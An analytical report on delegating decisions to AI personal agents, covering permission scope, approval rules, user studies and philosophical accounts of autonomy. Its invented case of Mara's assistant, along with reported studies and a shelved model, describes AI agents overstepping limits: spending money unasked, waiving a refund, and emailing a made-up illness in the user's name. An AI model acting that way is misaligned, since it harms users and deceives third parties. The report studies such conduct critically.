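# Autonomy, responsibility and dependence when software decides and speaks for users

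## What it means to delegate a decision to software

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person through tools such as her email, her browser or her payment account. If she asks about a cancelled train, a chatbot returns text, while an assistant can open the train company's website, fill in the claim form and submit it. Makers mostly sell these products as "personal agents", and engineers speak more broadly of "AI agents". That term has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, offers a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks on behalf of a user.

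People have long had lawyers, brokers and secretaries act on their behalf, and law and custom have settled what these helpers may do, what duties they owe and who is liable for their mistakes. Software now does some of the same work. How far those rules apply to software depends partly on what a person hands over when she tells a program to deal with something.

### Delegation and its neighbours

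To delegate is to give another person or a system the power to decide or act in one's place, within limits, while keeping the ability to take that power back. By this definition, much of what people do with software is not delegation.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, distinguishes tools from agents by what the user specifies. For most of the history of computing, users specified an action and the system executed it, as when someone changes a formula and the spreadsheet recomputes its cells. Someone who uses a tool this way still decides what to do. With an AI agent, the user specifies a goal, and the software decides how to reach it by breaking it into smaller tasks, selecting tools for them and adapting as results come in.

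How much people delegate to software depends on what their instructions leave open, more than on which product they use. "Buy seat 14C on the 9.40" leaves an assistant almost nothing to decide, so the person who types it is using a tool. "Get me home tonight" leaves open the airline, the price, the hour and perhaps whether to fly at all. The same program can receive both instructions. People who give short instructions usually leave more open than they had in mind.

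An adviser supplies facts or reasons, and the person who asked still makes the choice and acts on it. If Mara (an invented traveller whose case comes at the end of this section) asks which flight to take, reads the answer and books the ticket herself, she has delegated nothing. The distinction is less clear when people follow every recommendation without examining it. They can still decide for themselves but have stopped doing so, and an observer who saw only the outcomes could not tell them from people who had handed the decision over.

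Software can also replace people. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to carry out. The definition does not require that anyone grant the function to the system or be able to take it back. If an airline replaces its refund clerks with software, the airline has delegated the task, but the clerks have lost it. Unlike the clerks, a person who delegates can narrow the task, inspect the result or cancel the arrangement. If she loses the practical ability to do those things, because she no longer knows how or cannot find a way to turn the service off, her position becomes more like the clerks', even if the settings menu still lists those options.

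### The stages of a decision

"Letting the software decide" covers several jobs that can be delegated separately. The standard way of separating them comes from research on how people work with automated machinery. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished information acquisition (gathering the facts), information analysis (weighing the options), decision selection (choosing) and action implementation (carrying out the choice). Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. A traveller might let software find every flight that evening and then compare them herself. Another might do all the research and choose a flight herself, leaving only the payment form to the software.

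TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent* shows how a decision is divided between user and software in ordinary use. The reviewer asked Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, for a pair of shorts. The software asked his size, searched for a couple of minutes and returned a few options, one of them on sale. He agreed to the purchase and supplied his Amazon login. The software gathered all the options and did most of the work of weighing them, he chose, and both took part in the purchase.

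A person who picks between two pairs of shorts that software selected from thousands does make a choice, but a smaller one than "the user decides" suggests, because whoever gathers and weighs the options has already made much of the decision. This hardly matters for shorts, but it might for a refund if the software never shows the user one of the options.

The same reviewer then gave the software access to his inbox. It found an unopened message from his power company about checking his solar panels, asked him which of the proposed dates suited him, and had a reply ready for his approval a minute later. Before any weighing of options, the software had alerted him to a decision he did not know he had to make. This can be classed as gathering facts in the four-stage scheme, but it deserves separate notice when a program watches an inbox all day, because the program then influences which questions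 reach its user at all.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A traveller who used to compare flights now reads the software's comparison and has to judge whether to trust it, a task she may be worse at. They therefore proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

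Cheong and colleagues use a simpler model, a single scale of delegation: none for static webpages, light for digital platforms, heavy for AI agents, and full for human agents such as lawyers and employees. The scale shows well enough how far assistants have moved from websites, but it is a poor guide to any particular user's arrangement. Someone who lets an assistant read all her mail but send none has handed over nearly all of one stage and nothing of another, so no single level describes her arrangement. The top of the scale is also doubtful, because a lawyer must stay within the authority her client gives her, as Cheong and colleagues explain in their account of agency law.

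### Who the parties are

Any case of this kind involves four parties. The user gives the instructions. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds or runs the product in which people use it. A third party is anyone other than the user who deals with the assistant or is affected by its actions, such as an airline, a client or a colleague whose meeting it has moved. Instead of a developer and a deployer, Cheong and colleagues distinguish the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it and the one that builds the agent around it. They also count other people's agents as third parties, so the user's agent may well be negotiating with someone else's.

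One company can fill two of these roles, as Meta does by training the model behind Muse and running the product. In other products, different companies fill them. OpenAI's Presence, for example, is for companies that want to run their own agents. OpenAI supplies the components, and the customer decides on the policies, approved actions and escalation rules.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the software acts. With a personal assistant, the principal is normally the user. But when a passenger types a complaint into an airline's support chat, she is the user and the airline is the principal. The software's role towards her is roughly that of a clerk at the counter. If she sends her own assistant into that chat, one program acts for her and another acts for the airline.

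A user shares control of her AI assistant with others. The law can usually treat hiring a broker as a relation between two parties, but Cheong and colleagues stress that many things control an AI agent's behaviour at once: the user's prompt, the model weights set by the trainer, the deployer's standing instructions and safety filters, and the tools that the agent calls. The user can neither see nor change most of these. Cheong and colleagues even call the identity of the principal indeterminate. That is a fair description of who actually steers a personal assistant, but it seems too strong as a description of whom the assistant is supposed to serve, since its maker advertises that plainly.

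### Two meanings of "autonomy"

The word "autonomy" causes a lot of confusion in this field because engineers and philosophers use it for properties of different things. The Frontier Model Forum observes that agents vary widely in their degree of autonomy, meaning how far the software runs by itself. Cheong and colleagues break that property down. An agent is proactive if an event can start it, as when it drafts a reply after an important email arrives. It is adaptive if it can revise a plan without step-by-step instructions, for instance by rebooking flights and hotels after a delay. It has a long horizon if it can keep a task going for days or weeks, retrying whatever fails.

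In moral philosophy, and in most talk about how to live, autonomy means a person's government of her own life by her own values and judgement. Greater autonomy in the engineers' sense does not necessarily reduce or increase a user's autonomy in this one. An assistant that needs no supervision might free its user for the things she cares about, or it might run her affairs by standards she would reject if she examined them. A claim such as "the product increases autonomy" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

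From here on, this report uses "autonomy" only for persons and "independence" for what engineers call autonomy in software. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) draw a related distinction in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, where they write that "operational autonomy should never be confused with moral or legal agency". On their account, the human remains the principal and the software exercises authority she delegated. Its independence does not relieve the people behind it of responsibility for the goals they set and the permissions they grant.

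### What assistants on sale in late 2026 do without asking

Muse went on sale in the United States on 8 September 2026 and reached the United Kingdom in November. It had by then passed 11 million users in the US and Canada, according to Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for its user, and that it keeps working after she closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) adds chasing a refund. Meta has also signed agreements with British businesses that make their apps and websites easier for Muse to use. These businesses include the airline easyJet, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

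Meta's AI agent Muse searches, compares and plans on its own once the user has connected her accounts and given it a task. Before it sends an email or buys something, it shows her what it is about to do and waits for her approval. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, she can let Muse take steps without asking each time, and she decides how long that permission lasts. A second program, Sentinel, stands between Muse and the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that Muse does not refer everything because people who are asked about every small step may start to approve by reflex.

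OpenAI announced its own version, Dots, on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists arranging travel and scheduling meetings among its uses. The announcement, quoted in Bonifacic's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026), describes built-in rules for when a Dot acts independently and when it asks the user. Users can add their own rules, which, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), sort actions into those the Dot performs alone, those that need approval and those it may never perform. Between assignments, a Dot does background research through read-only connections, so it cannot send or change anything. It may, for example, find an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval.

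Of the four stages, both companies leave gathering and weighing almost entirely to the software and put their controls at choosing, mostly as an approval screen. This is how the companies say their products should behave. TechRadar's test agrees with Meta's description on purchases and email, but it involved one reviewer and a few errands, and The Paypers relays a Reuters report that Muse sent a Meta employee a message full of random bank balances. A bug that has since been fixed apparently caused most of the faults Reuters described.

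### Mara's cancelled flight

The evening before Mara is due to meet a client in another city, the airline cancels her flight. Her assistant has access to her email, her calendar and a stored payment card. She forwards it the airline's notice and types "sort it out".

The airline offers Mara either a cash refund or a voucher for a future trip, and accepting the voucher waives the refund. The assistant chooses the voucher. Before accepting it, the assistant shows the offer on Mara's phone, including the waiver, with a button marked "approve". She taps the button without reading the text above it.

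The assistant then buys Mara a seat on a later, more expensive flight without asking her. It also writes to the client from her address, again without asking, to say that she is ill and will arrive late. Mara is not ill, and she learns about the message when the client wishes her a quick recovery.

If Muse works as Meta describes, it would have stopped before the purchase and again before the email, so Mara's assistant runs on looser settings than Muse does. But her instruction is ordinary. It gave the assistant every stage of three decisions (what to take from the airline, which flight to book, and what to tell the client). The assistant returned only the choice of the voucher to her, and that took her about as long as a tap.

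Did "sort it out" give the assistant permission to spend more of Mara's money or sign away her refund? When she leaves matters like these to a program, is she still running her own affairs, or has she given up a little of that control? The client has read a false statement under her name, but it is unclear whether Mara lied to him, since she neither wrote it nor knew of it. The voucher may suit the airline better than it suits her, which raises the question of how hard the assistant bargained. Why do people tap to approve what they have not read, and would a better screen have helped? If she handles every cancellation this way, will she still be able to claim a refund by herself in five years? Somebody may deserve blame for the invented illness, but Mara, the deployer and the developer can each blame another. A court would ask the narrower questions of whether the waiver binds her and who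 pays the difference in fare.

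## How far an assistant's permission reaches

Mara's assistant could buy the more expensive flight because she had stored a payment card with it. Whether she had allowed the purchase depends instead on the assistant's scope, the limits of what a principal has allowed. Scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, by what means, at what cost, and when it has to stop and ask.

### Access, instructions and consent

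Software usually has much more access than any one errand requires. Mara may have connected her mailbox so that the assistant could find booking references, but the same connection also makes it able to email anyone she knows.

A principal's instructions to an assistant usually cover much less than its access allows, and they can also differ from what she would accept. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document in which the company describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Her words arguably cover the deletion, but hardly anyone who says this would accept it. A user might also accept something her instructions rule out. Someone who asks for a flight that lands before noon might happily take a free one that lands at 12:10. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a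 user who wanted recommendations on a piece of work and found the software rewriting it. The software had the access to edit the work, but he had asked only for advice.

Mara's reaction afterward is an unreliable guide to "what she would accept", because people judge differently once they know how things turned out. If the assistant books a reckless 25-minute connection and she makes it by luck, she may well be pleased, even if she would have refused it beforehand. A better test is what she would have answered if the assistant had asked her first and told her what it knew.

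### Express and implied permission

Permission is express when someone states it, and implied when they don't state it but anyone who understood the request would take it as included. A neighbour who agrees to water the plants and is given a key to the house has implied permission to turn on the tap or stand on a chair to reach the fern, and it would be strange if he rang to ask. He does not have permission to hold a dinner party there, even though nobody told him not to.

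Implied permission covers the ordinary ways of doing a task, and anything the two people already understand to be acceptable from each other's habits. It weakens as an act becomes more expensive, harder to undo or further from the task's purpose. An explicit refusal overrides it.

Mara's request to "sort it out" leaves almost everything implied. She does not say whether she cares most about reaching the client on time, spending little or getting her money back. She sets no price limit and does not mention the client. To fill these gaps in advance, she would have to think through flights she has not yet seen, which could take longer than rebooking the flight herself. Mittal and colleagues regard such gaps as unavoidable, and the assistant has to fill them somehow.

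Mara's instruction surely covers searching for other flights, and probably a free rebooking if the airline offers one. Whether it covers a more expensive ticket depends on the extra cost. Most travellers would accept an extra $30 and object to an extra $600, but Mara set no limit. Giving up the refund is harder to justify from her instruction, because she could reach her meeting without doing so. Many people would expect a helper to send the client a message warning him of a delay, but the helper still may not invent its contents.

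### OpenAI's rules on scope

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has rules for this problem under the heading "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" (here "autonomy" means the software's independence). OpenAI accepts that nobody wants to confirm every step of a trip booking, so it requires a scope that the user and the assistant both understand. The scope should settle which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money, time, access to data) and when the assistant must pause for approval.

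OpenAI's main example is a user who wants a business trip to London planned and booked through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model restates the job for her to confirm: flights on the given dates, non-stop if possible, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and all reservations complete within 24 hours. The user never mentioned a budget, so the model proposes a figure that she can correct. This exchange turns much of her implied permission into express permission. Mara's assistant could have done the same by writing, "I'll get you there before your meeting, spend up to $200 more than your original fare and ask for the refund in cash. All right?"

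A product's design can also set the scope of an assistant's permission, as when a programmer switches on a setting that lets a coding tool apply its changes directly. Either way, OpenAI wants a structured record of the scope, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can check and enforce it. A payment system can block any charge above a spending cap, but a cap that exists only in the conversation works only if the model follows it.

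Every scope must also have a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. Mara's "sort it out" made sense the evening before the meeting, but by the following afternoon it would no longer be a good reason to buy tickets. The same limits apply to any programs the assistant passes work to. OpenAI also prohibits certain high-risk activities, including deception, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. Under these rules, the invented illness falls outside Mara's scope, even on a generous reading of her three words.

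A second set of rules concerns side effects inside the scope. OpenAI's list includes buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and even opening a web address that contains someone's personal data. The assistant should keep such effects small and in proportion to the task, and prefer steps it can reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. It should take precautions, such as making a backup or doing a trial run, before a step that nobody can reverse. For instance, if a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it offers to archive them instead. For Mara, a free hold on a seat would be better than a refundable ticket, and a refundable ticket better than a non-refundable one. Waiving her refund would rank at or near the bottom.

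*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as a rubric, to be weighed against completing the task quickly and effectively. An assistant that applied this guidance without limit might never finish a task. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so the rules are poor evidence of how any product behaves at a given time.

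OpenAI published a new version of its model guidelines on 29 October 2026. It has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The rules on scope seem to remain, since Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the same London example and the same ban on crossing the limits for the user's benefit.

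The guidance on side effects used to be a "root" rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override. It is now a user-level rule, which a user can set aside by saying so. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the new text gives clearer directions on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regretted the demotion. The change probably makes little difference to someone like Mara, who could already say, when she agreed the scope, which side effects she would accept.

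The new examples are closer to her case. In one that Clubic reports, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline's staff say they make exceptions only for bereaved passengers. OpenAI does not read even such a broad instruction as permission to lie, so the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

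Express permission can carry unspoken conditions. A user may authorise the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if the supplier's bank details have changed, because the user presumably had in mind payments to the usual account. Prohibitions can also have unspoken limits. If a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and then wants a chocolate fondant, the model asks her once and orders it if she confirms. It orders cupcakes for her child's class without asking, because her instruction did not cover them.

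This interpretation has a limit. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says that the model may help a user reflect on what she wants but must not treat its forecast of her choice as "a decision the user has already made". Mara would have said yes, so the assistant has reason to expect her approval, but she has not given it.

### When obeying the limit is expensive

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "no exceptions apply" to an assistant's duty to stay within scope, even where stepping outside it seems best for the user. Suppose Mara had agreed to a limit of $300 for the replacement flight and gone to bed with her phone off. At midnight, the only seat left that would get her to the meeting costs $320, and the meeting would bring her a contract worth $20,000. The assistant messages her, gets no answer and lets the seat go. Mara loses the contract over $20 that she would almost certainly have agreed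 to spend, and she would not thank a human secretary for obeying the limit in the same situation.

The case looks easy because it stipulates what Mara would say, but the assistant can only estimate this. If it may exceed its limits whenever it is sure, it will also exceed them when it is sure but wrong, and Mara cannot tell in advance when that will happen. Suppose it overrides her limits a hundred times, gaining her $200 on 95 occasions and costing her $5,000 on the other five. She gains $19,000 and loses $25,000, even though the assistant was nearly always right. But these figures are invented and give the ban only limited support, since she would come out $4,000 ahead if each mistake cost $3,000.

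A stronger reason for the ban is that people rely on the limits they set. Mara could switch off her phone because she knew the most that the flight could cost her. If the assistant may break the limit for a good enough reason, she would have to stay awake or delegate less. The secretary's freedom to use her judgement most likely came from years of working for the same employer. Mara can give her assistant similar freedom in a sentence: "$300, or up to $600 if it's the last seat and I don't answer." OpenAI requires the assistant to notify the user and seek approval when it cannot finish a task within its scope. An assistant that sees fares climbing towards the limit at eight in the evening should tell Mara then, while she is still up.

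This reply works well for money but is less convincing for dangers that a sensible person would not think to mention while arranging a flight. Suppose that the assistant is searching Mara's inbox for the booking and finds an urgent warning of a gas leak at her father's house, but Mara does not answer when it tries to tell her. The 2025 text makes the duty to keep to the scope "subject to the chain of command", OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions prevail. A higher rule might therefore apply, but few users could say which. When setting up an account, the user could agree on an emergency contact whom the assistant may always alert. This would cover most such cases without giving the software general permission to overrule the user.

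### A rule for when to ask

Even a careful scope leaves some steps in doubt, and an assistant that asked about all of them would be useless. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the chance that the user does not want the action, *L* the loss if she does not, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* times *L*. If it asks, she pays *c* every time but never suffers *L*, assuming that she catches every error. So the assistant should ask when

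*pL* > *c*.

If there is a 2% chance that Mara dislikes the seat the assistant picks on the new flight, and the loss would be $20, then *pL* is $0.40. Interrupting her costs 50 cents' worth of attention, so the assistant should choose without asking. For the voucher, a 10% chance of a $400 loss makes *pL* $40, eighty times the cost of asking. Dividing *c* by *L* gives the highest chance of error at which the assistant should still choose without asking. That is 2.5% for the seat and about one in 800 for the voucher. An assistant is unlikely to be that certain about a stranger's taste for vouchers.

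The general idea is old in interactive software design. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interfaces in which person and program share the initiative. Under these principles, an automated agent should weigh the expected drawbacks of acting against those of deferring to the user.

Under this rule, reversible steps are also useful because they reduce the loss from a mistake. If Mara can cancel a ticket free of charge for a day, the loss from a wrong booking shrinks from the whole fare to the minute it takes to cancel, and the assistant has much less reason to interrupt her. The timing and grouping of questions change *c*. Six questions in one message at seven in the evening may disturb her hardly more than one would, while a single question at three in the morning disturbs her a good deal.

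The assumption that she catches every error is generous. If she catches only a fraction *q* of them, asking prevents only *q* times *pL* of the loss. At a *q* of 1%, the voucher question saves her 40 cents, which is less than it costs. Mara approved the waiver without reading it, so *q* was close to zero that evening and the question didn't help her. Asking more often doesn't help users who approve without reading, and it may make the habit worse.

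Often nobody can supply these numbers. The estimate of *p* usually has to come from the same model that may have misread the request, and a model that has misread "sort it out" will tend to rate its own reading as probable, so its estimate of *p* will be small when the true value is large. A record of past choices helps with aisle seats, which Mara may have chosen forty times, but it is of little use the first time an airline offers her a waiver. *L* is easy to find for a fare, but nobody can say how much Mara loses if her client finds out that she was never ill. The formula also omits the client's own losses.

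Companies therefore tend to fall back on fixed categories. Meta, for example, requires users to approve every purchase Muse makes. This rule is crude, since it treats a $3 purchase like a $300 one, but it does not depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability. The calculation is best kept for routine choices with a known price and a track record. A standing rule to ask is safer for acts that the user cannot undo and that other people will see.

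### What users object to

Pochampally and colleagues provide some evidence for drawing the line there. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All the students were familiar with chatbots but new to handing over tasks of this kind. Using invented documents and a test email account, they worked through five tasks: finding a tuition deadline, writing to a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the software from 1 to 5 on several scales.

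The students wanted the software to seek approval before acting most in the email task, which they rated 4.65 on average, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the email task and at least 3.80 for the others. They wanted approval least for the assignment check, even though it had the highest stakes of the five, probably because the software only named a file and left the student to act on it. All 20 students identified the missing confirmation step as a risk of the email task. In the planning task, eight were surprised that the software had saved a schedule file without telling them.

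Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user thinks the software did the work competently but wishes it had waited for her approval. They conclude that users will often tolerate imperfect output but not unauthorised acts that are irreversible or visible to others.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the rest, so some of the unhappiness may have been about quality. Testing the claim would require a comparison with students who got a bad result from software that had asked first, and the experiment had none. The researchers acknowledge that the email and the assignment check also differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't establish whether irreversibility or visibility mattered more.

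It is also debatable whether the email was unauthorised. The task was to draft and send it, so on a literal reading the software did as it was told. One student conceded having told OpenClaw to send the message once it was written, but still thought a person should review it first. The students' complaint is better evidence that many people expect to review a message even after telling an assistant to send it, an expectation that an assistant will miss if it follows only the wording.

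Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding tools and language models. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of software that handled a delegated task in a way its user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories. The software acted outside the task in 7.5% of the descriptions and took a consequential step without asking in another 4.2%. In 1.2%, it asked first although the user wanted it to proceed. The largest category, at 15.4%, was software that kept running without making progress.

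Those percentages show what people post about, which is a poor guide to what happens to them. The researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, and the ranking of failures by how many participants had encountered them was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easily they would notice it. The more serious a failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Consequential acts without permission were among the failures that people rated both serious and hard to notice. Unnecessary questions averaged only 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, which suggests that one interruption does little harm and supports a low value for *c* in the formula. That rating doesn't establish that the fortieth question of the day does equally little harm.

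Neither study settles whether people mind unauthorised acts more than wrong answers. Mittal and colleagues excluded simple failures of ability, so they cannot compare the two. Their participants were also heavy users, 45% of them in software engineering, and such people have better ways to recover than most. One described inspecting every change the software had made, discarding them all and redoing the work by hand, which Mara cannot do with an email her client has already read. That participant rated the episode slightly serious and was still inclined to delegate again.

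In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that OpenAI considered the failures serious enough to hold back a major product, but it does not show how often they occurred. The failures also count against the hope that models will learn to respect limits simply by becoming more capable. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to software developers in November. Its release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describe gains on demanding tasks but do not mention scope.

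## Whether handing over choices reduces a person's autonomy

An assistant can do only what its user has permitted and still leave her making few decisions of her own. Suppose Mara tightens her settings after the cancelled flight. The assistant now stays within a price limit and asks before it writes to a client, but it still runs her travel, bills, shopping and most of her diary. At the end of the month, she looks through the diary and finds that she chose very little of it. Whether she has lost any autonomy depends on what governing one's own life requires, and philosophers have given quite different answers.

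### Accounts of autonomy

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do something from desires about one's own desires. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he has rejected. The other is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but later philosophers built accounts of autonomy on his idea. On these accounts, a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she wants it to guide what she does.

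Gerald Dworkin developed such an account in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and wishes, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. By this definition, a man who enters a monastery and lets its rules order his day does not become less autonomous just by obeying them. By the same definition, Mara's arrangement does not reduce her autonomy if she has thought about it, stands by it and could change it.

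Joseph Raz thought that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described the autonomous person as part author of his own life. Such a person needs the mental abilities to plan and act, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man stuck for life in a pit with enough food, who can decide when to eat and sleep but can't decide anything important. The man might endorse all his desires and still have little control over the course of his life.

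An assistant can expand or reduce a user's options. A refund claim that takes four forms and an hour on hold is barely an option for a busy person, but it becomes a realistic one if software files it for her. The same software reduces her options if it shows her only three of sixty flights and leaves out the train.

The essays that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in *Relational Autonomy* (2000) reject the idea that an autonomous person must be self-sufficient. People learn to judge for themselves through their relationships with others, and bad relationships can damage that ability. On this view, depending on help does not in itself reduce autonomy. A woman who cannot use her hands and dictates every message to an assistant may have more control over her life with it than without it.

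The contributors disagree about whether endorsing a preference on reflection is enough to make it autonomous. In her own chapter, Stoljar argues that a woman's preference is not autonomous if it is based on an oppressive norm she has absorbed, even if she endorses it on reflection. Carolyn McLeod and Susan Sherwin emphasise self-trust, which people lose when others keep treating their judgement as worthless. By that standard, Mara's settings matter less than whether a year with the assistant has left her more or less willing to rely on her own judgement.

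Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, separates two dimensions of autonomy that AI can affect in different ways. Authenticity means that a person's goals are truly her own, and agency is her capacity to pursue them and influence the world. Frankfurt and Dworkin focus mostly on authenticity, while Raz's requirement of adequate options concerns agency more. If an assistant wins Mara a refund that she would never have pursued, her agency has grown. If it also decides which of her complaints are worth pursuing, without her considering the matter, her goals may have become a little less her own. Delegation can therefore increase a person's agency while reducing her authenticity.

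### The argument from delegation

A simple argument leads from delegation to lost autonomy:

1. A person governs herself only if the decisions that shape her life express her judgement.
2. A decision that her assistant makes does not express her judgement.
3. So each such decision that she delegates reduces her self-government.

The conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises, which state what self-government requires but not how it varies by degree. This can be fixed by changing the premises so that they say Mara governs herself more when more of the decisions that shape her life express her judgement. The argument also covers only decisions that shape a life. Choosing a seat on one flight doesn't shape Mara's life, but a thousand small choices about what she eats, what she reads and which invitations she accepts might do so together.

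Dworkin's monk is a counterexample to the requirement that life-shaping decisions express a person's own judgement. The abbot decides how the monk spends his days, but the monk chose to live under an abbot and still endorses that choice. Mara can likewise govern herself by deciding how her decisions get made. "Is More Choice Better than Less?", an essay in the same book, argues that more choice isn't always better, because choosing takes time and information and makes the chooser responsible for the result. If delegation saves Mara four hours a week of comparing fares and tariffs, she has about 200 more hours a year for decisions she cares about.

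The claim that an assistant's decisions do not express the user's judgement is also doubtful. Suppose Mara has told her assistant to prefer trains for journeys under four hours, avoid departures before seven and never pay more than $200 without asking. She occasionally checks the results and changes the rules if she dislikes what she sees. When the assistant books the 7.40 train, the booking expresses her judgement nearly as well as if she had made it herself. The claim is much more plausible for the night her flight was cancelled, when she told the assistant to "sort it out", because that instruction contained almost no judgement about refunds or fares.

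Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "express", which can be read in two ways. If a decision expresses Mara's judgement only when she makes it herself, her assistant's decisions never do. But by that standard, people who hire an accountant to make decisions for them don't govern that part of their lives either. If a decision can also express her judgement by following standards that she set and would stand by, the requirement is reasonable, but a well-instructed assistant meets it. The argument therefore fails against delegation in general, but it works against delegation with vague instructions that the user never revisits.

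Its defenders have two good replies. One is that the assistant helps to shape the preferences it serves. Suppose it orders Mara's dinner every night from the same three restaurants because they deliver on time. After six months, she likes their food best and would endorse the arrangement if asked. Her endorsement was supposed to show that the assistant follows her judgement, but the assistant's choices helped to produce it. Checking her endorsement against a still higher desire would not help if the assistant had influenced that desire too.

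Friends, parents and advertisers also shape people's preferences, so influence alone can't be the objection. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed looking at how a desire came about and whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. Mara might be content to learn that her tastes followed the delivery times, but she would probably object if they followed the restaurants' payments to the deployer.

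The other reply is that some preferences form only through choosing. Someone with job offers in two cities may not know how much she cares about living near her sister until she has to turn one down. She can't include this preference in her instructions to an assistant because she doesn't have it yet. If the assistant decides from her past behaviour, it relies on judgements she made about other things. This reply is strong for jobs, friendships and beliefs, but weak for electricity tariffs, where most people wouldn't form new preferences by choosing.

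### When deferring makes sense

Raz's theory of authority offers a test for such cases. He held that one person normally has authority over another if the other is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A ship's passenger who wants to survive a storm does better to obey the captain than to work out his own plan. The test applies separately to each matter and each person, so the captain has no such authority over which novel the passenger reads, or over another captain.

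Raz also recognised that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, a limit he called the independence condition in a later paper, *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He devised the test for bodies such as governments, whose directives are supposed to bind people, whereas Mara can overrule her assistant whenever she likes. But the test still suits a user who accepts her assistant's choices without reconsidering the reasons.

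Letting software choose a driving route usually passes the test easily. Software with live traffic data will usually get Mara to her client sooner than her own guess would, and hardly anyone thinks it important to choose their own turns. But the test covers all her reasons. If she would happily lose five minutes to drive along the river, or wants to learn her way around the city, software that considers only speed may follow her reasons worse than she would.

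Mara has more reason to delegate some pension decisions than others. If she leaves $50,000 invested for 30 years, it grows to about $216,000 at 5% a year and about $162,000 at 4%. An assistant that finds her an equivalent fund with fees one percentage point lower therefore makes her about $54,000 richer, which is what she wants from the pension, so she has little reason to compare the fees herself. She has good reason to decide for herself how much risk she can live with, when she wants to stop working and whether she is willing to own tobacco shares, because those questions are about her values. The test is also hard to apply here, because it may take Mara decades to find out whether the assistant's judgement was better than hers.

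Suppose someone proposes to Mara, and software trained on thousands of couples can predict better than she can whether she will be glad of the marriage in twenty years. She could sensibly consider the forecast. But if she simply adopts its answer, something has gone wrong even if the forecast is correct, because her suitor asked whether she wanted to marry him, and the software only predicts whether she will be glad she did. Part of the value of her acceptance is that she gave it for her own reasons.

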